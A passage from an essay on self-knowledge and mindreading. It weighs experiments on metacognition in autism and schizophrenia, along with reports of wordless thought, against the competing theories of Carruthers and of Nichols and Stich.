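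Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested the claim about autism in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020). They asked 25 autistic children and adolescents, and 25 others of similar age and IQ, to choose between two patches on a screen, for example by picking the lighter blue one. After each choice, the researchers asked "Are you confident?" A confident answer won 30 points if the choice was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while an unconfident answer won or lost 10. In another version, modelled on experiments with monkeys, participants bet the same points by picking one of two shapes, with no mention of confidence.

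They then tried to overload the same ability in students. Some did one of the tasks alone. Others did it while they listened to short phrases and picked the word that described the speaker's emotion or state of mind. These scores measure how well confidence or betting distinguished right choices from wrong ones, on a scale like that of *d′*:

| Group | Saying whether they were confident | Betting with shapes |
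|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Comparison children and adolescents | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| Students doing the task alone | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| Students also judging speakers' states of mind | 1.13 | 1.33 |

The groups differed reliably only when they had to say whether they were confident. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that people judge their own confidence with the same faculty they use to read other minds. They think people can bet well without it, because an easy choice feels good and makes a risky bet more appealing.

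However, judging emotions might simply be more tiring. To check, the researchers had other students report whether the speaker was male or female. On their preferred measure, which allows for how well people judged the patches, these students did no worse than those who worked alone. But on the measure in the table, those who heard ordinary sentences scored 1.14, almost exactly the same as students who judged states of mind, while those who heard the sentences with the words in reverse order scored 1.43. The researchers accept that judging states of mind may have needed more attention. The evidence that reading minds in particular impaired performance is therefore fairly weak.

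Other studies of autism have had mixed results. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that among students and the general public, people with more autistic traits judged their own accuracy less well. Adults diagnosed with autism did as well as a matched group but took longer. In 2025, *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* reported that autistic people were worse at mentally rotating objects but better at judging how well they had done. A 2026 experiment, *Dissociation between implicit and explicit gaze perception and their metacognitive representations*, found a moderate link between autistic traits and poorer insight when people reported explicitly on where others were looking (a correlation of −0.34), but no link when the test was indirect.

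Nichols and Stich would be right about half of their case if autistic people had no special difficulty knowing their own minds. Experiments do not consistently show this, but they do not show the clear deficit that Carruthers predicts either. Autistic people vary in how much trouble they have understanding other minds, and some could have learned to describe their own minds by a slower route, which would fit the extra time they took in the experiments.

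The evidence on schizophrenia supports Nichols and Stich's claims about self-knowledge better than their claims about understanding other people. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (Hohendorf and Bauer, 2023) reviewed 20 studies and found that people with symptoms related to psychosis were moderately worse at telling when their answers were right. But *Characteristics of theory of mind impairment and its relationship with clinical symptoms* (Wu, Song and Shen, 2023) reports that many studies have also found that people with schizophrenia have difficulty understanding others. *Dissociation of understanding from applying others' false beliefs in remitted schizophrenia* (Wang, Roberts and Xu, 2013) notes that patients whose symptoms have receded can often recognise false beliefs in other people. So the ability to read other minds may recover while the illness remains,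 but the evidence doesn't show that these patients are excellent at it in general.

Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is controlling their movements. Nichols and Stich attribute this to the patients' failure to monitor their own intentions. *Sense of agency and its disturbances* reviews another explanation, that the brain predicts badly how a movement will feel, so the movement comes as a surprise. Carruthers could accept this explanation, because a person whose arm feels as if somebody else moved it may be sensibly interpreting misleading evidence.

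### Thoughts without words or images

Suppose Nora stops thinking in words, pictures nothing, and feels nothing in her body, but still knows she is wondering whether to order. According to Carruthers's theory, she could know this only from her situation. Hurlburt's participants often describe such moments. One was wondering whether the friend picking her up would bring his car or his truck, and reported no words or images of either. Observers at Würzburg described similar thoughts, but Titchener's observers in America denied having them.

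Detection accounts explain these reports easily, since a mechanism that copies beliefs and wishes can work whether or not pictures accompany them. Transparency accounts can explain many of the reports too. The woman only had to think about the car and the truck, and notice that the question was open.

Carruthers replies that she had plenty of other evidence. She knew that her friend was on his way, that he owned two vehicles, and perhaps that she had just looked out of the window. Her mind-reading faculty could have inferred from this that she was wondering which he would bring, fast enough to seem like direct knowledge. She might also have had a brief image and forgotten it before she answered. This explanation is possible, but it requires a very good guess, because a person waiting for a lift could be thinking about many things.

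An experiment could decide between these theories by removing every clue to what people were thinking and then checking whether they still knew. Split-brain researchers did something like this when they held a patient still, and he could no longer say that the word he had been shown was "boxer". With a healthy person, they would have to remove inner speech, imagery, bodily feelings and any knowledge of her surroundings, and find another way to learn what she was thinking.
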